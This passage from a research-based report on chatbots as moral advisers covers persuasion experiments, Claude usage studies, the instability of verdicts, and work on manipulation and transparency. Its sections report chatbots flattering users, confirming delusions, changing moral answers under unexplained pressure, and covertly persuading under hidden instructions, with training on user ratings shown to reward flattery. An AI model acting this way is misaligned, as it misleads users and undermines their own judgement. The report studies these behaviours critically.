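| Length of session | 50-minute discussion, plus a ten-page article and an optional 11-minute video | About 7 minutes |
| Act measured | Buying food with meat on campus | Signing a real petition |
| Time of measurement | Over several weeks after the class | Straight after the chat |
| Control group | Class on giving to charity | Chat about a neutral topic |
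| Effect | Share of larger purchases containing meat fell by 7 pp, with no change in the control group | Share of people who signed rose by 19.7 pp |

The class's effect is measured as a share of purchases and the chatbot's as a share of people, so the chatbot's number being nearly three times as large, after a much shorter session, doesn't by itself show that it achieved more. Suppose that each student makes 20 larger purchases in the weeks after the class. For every 100 students, a drop of 7 percentage points means 140 fewer purchases with meat, while the chatbot produces about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people. Experiments on persuasion can't settle which result matters more, because that depends on what you think of meat and of the petition.

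Buying less meat is also harder than signing. Signing takes a minute and means accepting some emails, while buying less meat requires repeatedly giving up food you like when nobody is asking you to.

The chatbot also asked for the act that the researchers then measured. The closest equivalent in the meat classes is the 24-hour pledge that 39% of students took in 2019. The pledge had no control group, so the 39% doesn't measure the effect of the class. But if the researchers studying the classes had measured only the pledge, the class might have looked more powerful than the chatbot.

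A different pair of studies favours training instead. After four and a half months, the AI fundraiser for Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations. Students at Occidental College who heard a 50-minute talk on meat and climate change were still eating less meat up to three years later. This comparison is no fairer than the first, because it compares a one-off donation with an eating habit.

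### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would randomly assign people to a training course, an AI adviser, a plain text, or no intervention. The first three would cover the same cases and arguments. Comparing the AI with the text would show whether conversation adds anything, and comparing the course with the text would show whether a teacher and classmates do.

The researchers would then have to observe conduct without people realising that it had anything to do with the course or the chatbot. If the subject were keeping promises, what looks like an unrelated survey company could, three months later, pay everyone $5 in advance for promising to fill in a dull questionnaire the following week. The researchers would record who filled it in. An ethics committee would have to approve the deception, and the researchers would have to explain it to the participants afterwards. But they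 would be recording a real act that takes some effort, and they wouldn't have to rely on people's memory of it.

The researchers would also have to decide whether people keep the AI adviser during those three months. Taking it away tests whether people learned anything, which is what Lara cares about. Someone waiting for a promised favour cares whether having an adviser makes people behave better, and the researchers can test that by letting people keep it. Ideally, they would choose at random who keeps it and record how often those people use it. The other groups will probably use chatbots too, and the researchers can't realistically keep a control group away from AI for three months, so they should ask those groups about their chatbot use.

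Such a trial would have to be large. Say that 40% of untreated people keep the promise and 45% do so after the course. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, a common approximation is:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ gap²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.425, and the gap is 0.05. The 16 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance. This gives 16 × 0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and about 6,240 for four groups. With 40 people per group, as in Bae and colleagues' second study, the gap would have to be about 31 percentage points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

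The course group would need to be larger still, because classmates influence each other, so each student adds less information. If classes have 20 students and the correlation between classmates' behaviour is only 0.02, researchers would multiply the number of people by 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, which gives about 2,150. The correlation could well be higher, given how much the share of students who took the meat pledge varied between classes.

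It is harder to find out which of two effective methods is better than whether either works. If 45% of people kept the promise after the course and 47% did after using the AI, detecting the difference would take nearly 10,000 people per group. A trial with 1,560 per group would probably find no significant difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI is as good as training. It would be more accurate to report a range, such as the AI being between 1 percentage point worse and 5 points better than the course.

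The petition experiments showed that researchers can recruit thousands of people for the AI group. Teaching a course to more than 1,500 people is the expensive part, and several universities would probably have to share it. Researchers would also have to prevent the loss of participants that Crabtree and colleagues had. Using records that people leave anyway, such as the receipts at Riverside, would help because participants wouldn't have to answer another survey.

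### AI as part of a course

A university that already teaches ethics may care more about whether a chatbot would improve the course than about replacing it. The researchers could test this by adding a fifth group that takes the course and then practises with the AI, and comparing it with the group that takes only the course.

There are good reasons to expect some benefit from practising with a chatbot. In the meta-analysis of research integrity training, practical courses had larger effects on moral judgement than courses that only discussed cases. But role play takes time and skilled facilitators, as Seo and colleagues point out, and it can be embarrassing. A student can practise alone, as often as they like, with a chatbot playing a supervisor who deleted inconvenient data. The chatbot could also provide a short refresher a month after a course, when the effects may have begun to fade.

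Students would have to do the practice, though. In Bae and colleagues' first study, more than half of the chatbot users dropped out within four weeks, even though participants received course credit or money. Students may not use a chatbot even if it is available at any hour, whereas a compulsory seminar at least gets them to attend.

The AI would also have to disagree with its users. Students in Seo and colleagues' study complained that the AI participants accepted almost everything they said, even when it clashed with the values the AI was supposed to defend. The students rated their classmates as contributing more than the AI, offering more distinct perspectives and having more influence on their thinking.

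Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AI participants, when an even spread would have been 60%. Several said that questioning a machine felt less awkward than questioning a person. This makes AI comfortable for a first attempt, but it could weaken the course if students stop questioning each other, because classes may work partly through classmates' influence on one another.

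## What people ask deployed chatbots about right and wrong

In the experiments and courses described so far, a researcher or teacher arranged for people to get moral advice. In ordinary use, people choose their own questions, which concern real partners, parents and employers. Most of the evidence about this use comes from AI companies' records of conversations. Researchers can see what people asked and what the chatbot replied, but seldom what happened afterwards.

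### How common the questions are

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The most common topics were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%).

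Ethics had its own category, which must have been smaller than the fourth largest, money, and so made up less than about 0.7% of all conversations. That figure undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its main topic. A question about whether to lend money to an unreliable brother would probably count under money or relationships. Anthropic also left out requests for general opinions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

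The share may be higher for other chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that people used the consumer version of ChatGPT mainly for personal and exploratory purposes, and Claude mainly for work.

Surveys give larger numbers than studies of conversations because they count people. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice every week may still use it mostly for spreadsheets. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice. Blumberg (2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which more than half of respondents had asked AI for financial advice. These figures don't separate moral questions from other requests for advice.

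Outsiders can't easily check the companies' figures. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complains that there is "no independent source to corroborate" them. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups each analyse about 250,000 conversations, but only with the company's own tool.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

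*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, searches 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases in which the chatbot might take over its users' judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those that raised no concern, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest and summarised groups of similar cases.

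The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so the researchers mainly rate the *potential* for each problem, from none to severe.

| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe |
| --- | --- |
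| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion, for instance about a government plot, or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot ("I only trust your ethical guidance") |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Under this definition, deference isn't necessarily harmful. Anna, who kept her promise because a chatbot told her to, is disempowered only if keeping it clashes with her own values. Losing a skill doesn't automatically count as disempowerment either, and the researchers compare it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. Lara would find the definition too lenient, because someone could avoid disempowerment without ever examining a reason.

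Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, but each type occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have over 10,000 of each type daily.

Milder cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

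These rates are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation the human hadn't rated severe.

### When the chatbot acts as judge

The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right". Claude often judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to end the relationship.

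Users most often wanted chatbots to judge someone else in their lives, rather than their own conduct. The experiments in earlier sections mostly asked people what they should do, as in the laptop case. Judging an absent partner is harder because the chatbot can hear only the user's side.

Users nearly always sought these verdicts and rarely disputed them. This is less surprising given that the study selected conversations for signs that the user was relying on Claude's moral judgement. Anthropic found that people seeking guidance more generally pushed back more often, in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of those on other topics.

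Models differ in how often they give a verdict. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, put 690 simulated questions about everyday conflicts, such as "Was I wrong?", to four models, and none refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the conflict without giving one.

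Some users seem to like having a chatbot act as a judge. *Who's in Charge?* also covers more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or acted in ways that weren't true to their values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret.

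In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What a transcript leaves out

The researchers also searched the main sample for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users, for instance, had sent a partner a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements.

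There may still have been cases, because a user was counted only if they recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who leaves a partner on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later won't be counted. Researchers also can't tell when a user types "you're right", thinks it over for a week and does the opposite.

Transcripts also can't show what people would have done without the chatbot. Some had already decided, and others would have heard the same advice from a friend. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of the people who sought guidance mentioned that they had also turned to other sources, including friends, family and professionals.

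Researchers also have difficulty telling from a transcript whether a verdict was wrong because, like Claude, they have only the user's account. Some of the partners Claude called "abusive" presumably were, and some of those users may be better off for having been told.

### Whether following the advice helps

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fills some of these gaps because it had a control group and a follow-up two to three weeks later, which about 95% of its 2,302 participants answered. Most people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did most of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies.

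Following the advice didn't clearly make people happier. People who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but there was no detectable difference by the follow-up.

People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, both in the group that discussed problems and in the hobby group. The advice itself may not be the reason, since people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later.

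In the trial, participants whose chatbot had their personal details were slightly more likely to say they had followed its advice than those whose chatbot lacked them (77.7% against 73.6%). They also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, though not higher than the hobby group. Everyday chatbots may have far more information about their users, so the effect on following advice could be larger in real life.

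However, well-being is a strange measure of *moral* advice. If a chatbot persuades you to sell your uncle the laptop for $200, you lose $100 and he gets what you promised him. A trial that asked only how you felt afterwards could count good advice as useless. To find out whether moral advice helps, researchers would also have to ask the other people it affects.

### The same story told differently

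People tend to rate AI advice highly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked LLMs' advice above the most popular replies on Reddit. But ranking single replies can't show whether an LLM would give the same advice if the user had described the problem differently.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. They then judged 11 rewritten versions of each story, for a total of 129,156 judgements.

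| What changed in the story | Example | Share of verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trivial detail | Adding that the weather was warm | 7.5% |
| A cue about who is to blame | Adding that everyone the narrator asked took their side | 10.8% |
| The point of view | Writing "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |

Some of this variation is random. When a model judged an identical story three times, its verdicts differed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. So trivial edits made about as much difference as asking again, while changing the point of view made much more.

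In one story, a man questions whether his anxious girlfriend should have tea with caffeine in it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

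Some of these changes are defensible, since a sensible human judge might also trust someone less for insisting he is innocent, or read an outsider's account differently from a participant's. The first-person rewrites also asked whether the narrator was "at fault", which isn't quite what the forum asks. Still, human checkers who read a sample of 100 rewrites agreed that every one kept the central conflict of the original. Across the 11 versions, 58% of the changed verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to not blaming them, or the reverse.

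The instructions also affected verdicts. Asking models to give an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than anything in the story, but the comparison isn't fair because they tested instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, over half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable.

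In the test most relevant to everyday use, models received the story with no instructions. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered support and practical suggestions instead. A model may therefore judge people much more harshly in a test than in a chat.

### Pressure in the right and wrong direction

A good adviser should change its answer when you point out a mistake, but not just because you push. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models respond differently to corrections and pressure. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two possible answers. They then added an unexplained claim that experts or most people favoured one answer. The experiment produced 972,000 responses.

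The table shows how often the most strongly worded notes changed a model's answer.

| Type of question | Note pushed a right answer towards the wrong one | Note pushed a wrong answer towards the right one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Models followed the note more often when it was right if the question was factual, but its direction made no difference on moral questions, a pattern Kim and Flanigan call "direction-blind" compliance.

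The moral result is questionable, though, because "right" here means matching the labels in a set of test questions, and before any pressure the models' moral answers matched those labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If the labels are unrelated to how a model answers, calling one note helpful and another misleading is arbitrary, and the two rates should be about equal whatever the model's moral sense.

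Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed. The two rates were still close, but the published counts imply that even these answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time, no better than chance. Something may therefore be wrong with the labels or with how the questions were converted into two options, so the study can't show that models are unable to tell good moral pressure from bad.

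A note that merely appeals to authority or popularity can change many of a model's moral answers. The share that changed ranged from about 10% for one Llama model to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Telling models to judge independently roughly halved the rate. Asking them to reason briefly first raised it to about 51%, often because the models accepted the note's claim in their reasoning. A user could then read a plausible argument that the model produced only because of the note.

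Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of real guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, because people may push back more on hard questions. The two experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

### Why unsteady verdicts matter more if users defer

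Suppose a chatbot tells you to keep your promise to your uncle, but would have told you to sell the laptop online if you had described the problem as a stranger's. If you weigh its reasons, as Ben does, the damage is limited, because you could still have rejected the other argument if you found it weak. Anna takes the chatbot's word, so the wording of her question determines what happens to the laptop.

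She also can't notice this, because she sees only one reply. If she asked two friends and they disagreed, she would at least learn that the question is hard. Experiments on deference suggest that people may accept any advice that seems good enough, and either reply about the laptop would probably seem good enough to her.

Inconsistent verdicts also weaken the argument that you should defer to a better judge. If two versions of a story describe the same case, then, as with the repeated dilemmas discussed earlier, the average error rate is at least half the share of verdicts that change. A change in 24.3% of verdicts would therefore imply an error rate of at least 12%, more than the 10% assumed for the adviser in the earlier example. However, some changes are minor, such as from blaming the other party to blaming no one, and people's own verdicts may also depend on how a story is told.

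### Many users and a few advisers

Some people worry that chatbots will make everyone's moral views more alike, which could leave few people able to notice a shared mistake. Suppose 1,000 people face the same dilemma and each asks a different friend. If the friends are wrong 30% of the time, about 300 people get bad advice, and the other 700 can argue with them. If all 1,000 instead follow one chatbot that is wrong on 10% of dilemmas, they go wrong less often, but when they do, they all make the same mistake.

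No study described here has tested this argument, because none measured whether people who use the same chatbot come to hold more similar moral views. It could happen, since each of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved users towards one set of principles, but the researchers had told those chatbots what to argue for.

Any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models agreed on between 63% and 77% of stories. The study didn't compare this with agreement between people, so it is unclear whether the models' verdicts are more uniform than people's. Users who describe the same problem differently may also get different verdicts, which would make the advice less uniform. But this variation is a poor substitute for real moral diversity, in which people disagree because they notice or care about different things.

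Chatbots could even preserve disagreements by siding with whoever is asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of such disputes when each side was presented separately. You and your uncle might consult the same chatbot about the laptop and both feel vindicated.

Researchers could test whether chatbots make people's moral views more uniform by asking people about a set of dilemmas, randomly assigning them to use one chatbot, a mixture of chatbots or none for several months, and then asking again. They would need to compare the spread of answers in each group, because everyone's answers could move towards the average without changing it.

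## Persuasive design, autonomy and safeguards

An adviser can change your moral views without wronging you, as friends and teachers often do. On a common view, influence respects your autonomy if you can see what you are responding to, judge it and reject it. Philosophers use the word "manipulation" for influence that fails this sort of test, but they disagree about what exactly goes wrong. Their disagreement matters for chatbot design because companies can change how much a chatbot flatters people, how much it says and which replies its training rewards.

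### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose three chatbots each try to get you to keep your promise to your uncle. The open arguer tells you what it thinks you should do and why. The covert coach calls itself neutral and asks gentle questions, but its owner has instructed it to make people keep their promises. The flooder states its view openly and, in a few seconds, backs it with forty true statements about trust in families, fraud by online buyers and how fast laptops lose value. It leaves out everything that favours selling online.

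Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader openly offers you reasons and a coercer openly takes away your options, but a manipulator steers you in a way you don't notice and couldn't easily notice, typically by exploiting a weakness in how you decide. Other philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, so you end up with a belief or a plan without having properly thought about it. On a third account, manipulation is exploiting a weakness such as guilt, vanity or tiredness, whether or not you notice.

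| Chatbot | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass your reasoning? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open arguer | No | No | No |
| Covert coach | Yes | Not if it asks good questions | Perhaps, if you trust anyone who seems neutral |
| Flooder | Partly, because you can't see what it left out | Perhaps, if you stop checking and go along with it | Yes, your limited time and attention |

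The covert coach is the clearest case of hidden influence. But suppose Ben keeps his promise because one of its questions made him realise that his uncle had stopped looking for a laptop. He has thought about it and has a good reason, which he would still have if he found out about the coach's instructions. Someone who thinks manipulation bypasses reason could say that the coach deceived Ben about itself but didn't manipulate his decision.

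Each account also has counterexamples. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. If your mother sighs that your uncle never gets anything nice, you know what she is doing, and it may work anyway. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulators can even use good arguments, for instance when they don't care whether the arguments are good and would also use bad ones. Making use of a weakness isn't always exploitation either. Reminders work because people forget things, and people don't generally object to them.

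The account you accept affects which safeguards you will want. A notice revealing the coach's instructions would end the concealment, but it would do little for someone facing forty true statements, who needs more time or the facts on the other side.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

A sycophantic chatbot is harder to classify because it approves of whatever you were already inclined to do, rather than steering you towards a particular choice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines the effects.

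They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum whose users had blamed the poster every time.

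These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. A model that endorsed the action in nearly all of those 885 replies would therefore have endorsed it in less than a third of the total.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. The 2025 preprint covered only two experiments, and the *Science* version adds the one in which participants believed the reply came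 from either a person or an AI.

The table shows how people who got flattery differed from people who got criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the label | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
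| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering replies. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference. For example, a flattering reply about the laptop would focus on your education and say little about your uncle.

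Cheng and colleagues write that flattery *reduced* people's willingness to make amends, but no group went without advice or read a neutral reply, so criticism may instead have made people more apologetic while flattery left them roughly where they started. Maier and colleagues' chatbot, which endorsed most people's plans, didn't clearly change what they gave to charity compared with no advice. The cause of the difference between flattery and criticism matters if you want to know whether flattery is worse than not asking at all, but not if you are choosing between a flattering chatbot and a critical one.

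More willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement. Some of the 800 people with real conflicts were presumably in the right, and a critical chatbot that had only their side of the story may have pushed them to apologise needlessly. The experiments also measured only intentions and messages, so nobody knows how many people made up with their friends or relatives.

The results on trust are clearer. People preferred the flattering adviser and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Flattery also had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. These people didn't notice how the flattery was influencing them. Susser and colleagues worry about this kind of unnoticed influence, although in this case nobody had tried to hide it.

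Many philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention, which a flattering chatbot may lack. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by asking whether a system behaves *as if* it were covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. A chatbot that flatters because its training rewarded it for pleasing users might qualify. In a Stanford University release (2026), Cheng also worried that people would lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, but one conversation is too short to test that.

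### Personal details, piles of facts and a friendly tone

A chatbot that knows you well could target your weak points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a mild version of this on 76,977 people in the UK. Chatbots tried to persuade them on 707 political issues, and some chatbots had information about the person, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their politics. Personalisation added about 0.4 points to an average opinion shift of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

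This is reassuring about short chats with strangers. But if you have told a chatbot about your divorce and your quarrels with your sister, it has far more information to use than a questionnaire provides. Having personal information about the user isn't objectionable in itself. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser couldn't work without information about your values, and a chatbot that appeals to those values treats you quite differently from one that appeals to your fear of being alone.

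The number of facts mattered more than personalisation. In the same experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that led to more factual claims tended to persuade people more. In the debates described earlier, AI lost its lead over coached humans when it had to write at their length and speed.

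However, this doesn't hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instructions about facts on 2025 models in the US. In their first study, the instructions made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The median participant typed 68 words and received 614 from the chatbot.

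The flooder used only true facts, but the models in the UK experiments often made false claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Requiring chatbots to tell the truth would be worthwhile for its own sake, but it might therefore not make them much less persuasive.

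In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared warm, informal replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a flattering chatbot sound less human probably wouldn't help much. But participants read only one reply, which is too little exposure to test Lara's worry about users growing attached to a human-like assistant.

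### Training on what people reward

Companies can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. With two open models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. Still, the method made a small model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

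Training can make a model more persuasive even when that isn't the developer's goal. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in the training, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

Flattery could arise in a similar way. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher than critical ones. Participants were also more inclined to use the flattering model again, which matters to companies that sell subscriptions or advertising. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem.

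Market pressure may still reduce the most obvious flattery from chatbots. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after people complained that it was absurdly flattering, and a business that asks a chatbot to check a contract has no use for praise. But users can only complain about flattery they notice, so market pressure may not remove flattering answers that they consider objective.

### The costs of refusing to persuade

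A company could try to avoid these risks by forbidding its chatbot to persuade anyone. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, came close to doing so. It included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI later softened this. In *sharing the latest model spec*, it asked models to avoid steering users with an agenda, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that the new version included the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

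A chatbot that refuses to persuade its users can harm other people. Suppose you mention to a chatbot that your uncle has turned down another laptop because you promised him yours, and that you are about to sell it to someone else. If the chatbot won't argue with you, your uncle may be left without a laptop, while the website offering you $300 is free to persuade you to sell.

Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that lists your options without recommending one may therefore leave you more confident in a bad plan.

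People may also be glad that they were persuaded. If a chatbot talks you into apologising to your sister and you are close again a year later, it seems odd to say that the chatbot violated your autonomy. Defenders of persuasion can argue that influence is acceptable when the person knows how it worked and still endorses the change.

A person's endorsement of an adviser's influence may be a result of that influence. Suppose a chatbot convinces you that loyalty matters more than money. You will then judge the conversation by your new values and approve of it. If it had convinced you that loyalty is foolish, you might well approve of that too. People like chatbots that flatter them, which shows that their approval is weak evidence that an adviser did them any good.

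John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a stricter test. Roughly, a desire is your own if you wouldn't have resisted the process that gave you it, had you paid attention to that process, and if nothing had impaired your ability to reflect on it. Someone's approval therefore doesn't count if the influence damaged their ability to think critically. It is less clear what the test implies about someone who can still reflect well, but does so using values that a chatbot supplied.

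It is reasonable to require that people's approval of a chatbot's influence not depend on that influence. Their approval can't be free of all influence, because their parents and friends shaped the values they judge by. One safeguard is to ask for approval beforehand. If you tell a chatbot in January to argue with you whenever you plan to break a promise, its arguments in June have your earlier consent. Another is to show people the chatbot's instructions and the best case for the other side before asking whether they are glad it influenced them.

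Researchers could also measure how informative approval is. They could assign people to one of two opposed chatbots, as Lyu and colleagues did, and ask both groups some weeks later whether they are pleased with how their views changed. If both groups were equally pleased, their approval would not show which change was better.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. In the last week of July, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

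Everyone got the same chatbot but was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group saw no notice, and the second saw a prominent AI label. The third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
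| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no detectable effect, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 4 points. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The result agrees with the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Wolff, in which labels made little difference. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI, but flattery influenced them just as much.

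Revealing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't detectably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, and they didn't leave early.

Because everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot, some of the shift in each group may have come from answering twice. If that accounts for 2 points of each group's shift, the instructions removed about 60% of the chatbot's effect. But some people who had just read that a chatbot was designed to persuade them may have been reluctant to admit that they had been persuaded.

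The notice may have led people to dismiss good arguments along with bad ones, so a smaller shift isn't necessarily a better judgement. A similar notice might also halve the effect of a chatbot that encourages people to stop smoking. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the arguments and checking whether the notice mainly weakens the bad ones. If manipulation is hidden influence, though, the notice worked regardless, because the people who still changed their minds knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

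Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to such notices and stop paying attention. They chose issues on which chatbots had previously been persuasive, and they can't say which part of the notice made the difference. The biggest practical problem is that a notice's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that notices should be binding and open to audit.

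Publishing a chatbot's instructions is a better safeguard for a campaign's chatbot than for an ordinary moral adviser. A general chatbot's flattery comes mostly from its training, so its instructions wouldn't reveal it. A company could warn users that the chatbot tends to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

### Asking questions and showing both sides

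There is less evidence for safeguards within the replies themselves. Teng and colleagues' covert coach also persuaded people through questions, so a Socratic style doesn't by itself protect them from an adviser with a hidden aim. A Socratic adviser with no hidden aim may well do better, but to find out, researchers would have to compare it with an adviser that gives verdicts using the same arguments, and see which adviser's users handle a new case better.

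Showing both sides might counter the flooder's selective facts, but it can also make a message more persuasive. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise opposing arguments and rebut them are more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that raise them without a rebuttal are generally less persuasive. A chatbot that mentions your need for money only to explain it away may therefore look balanced while using a persuasive technique.

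In Wolff's third study, two advisers sometimes disagreed. The study comes closest to testing two-sided moral advice from AI, but it couldn't show whether seeing both sides led to better decisions. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead when one has a much weaker case. For example, few people would want a chatbot to present equally polished cases for reporting a die roll honestly and for lying about it.

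### What the EU bans

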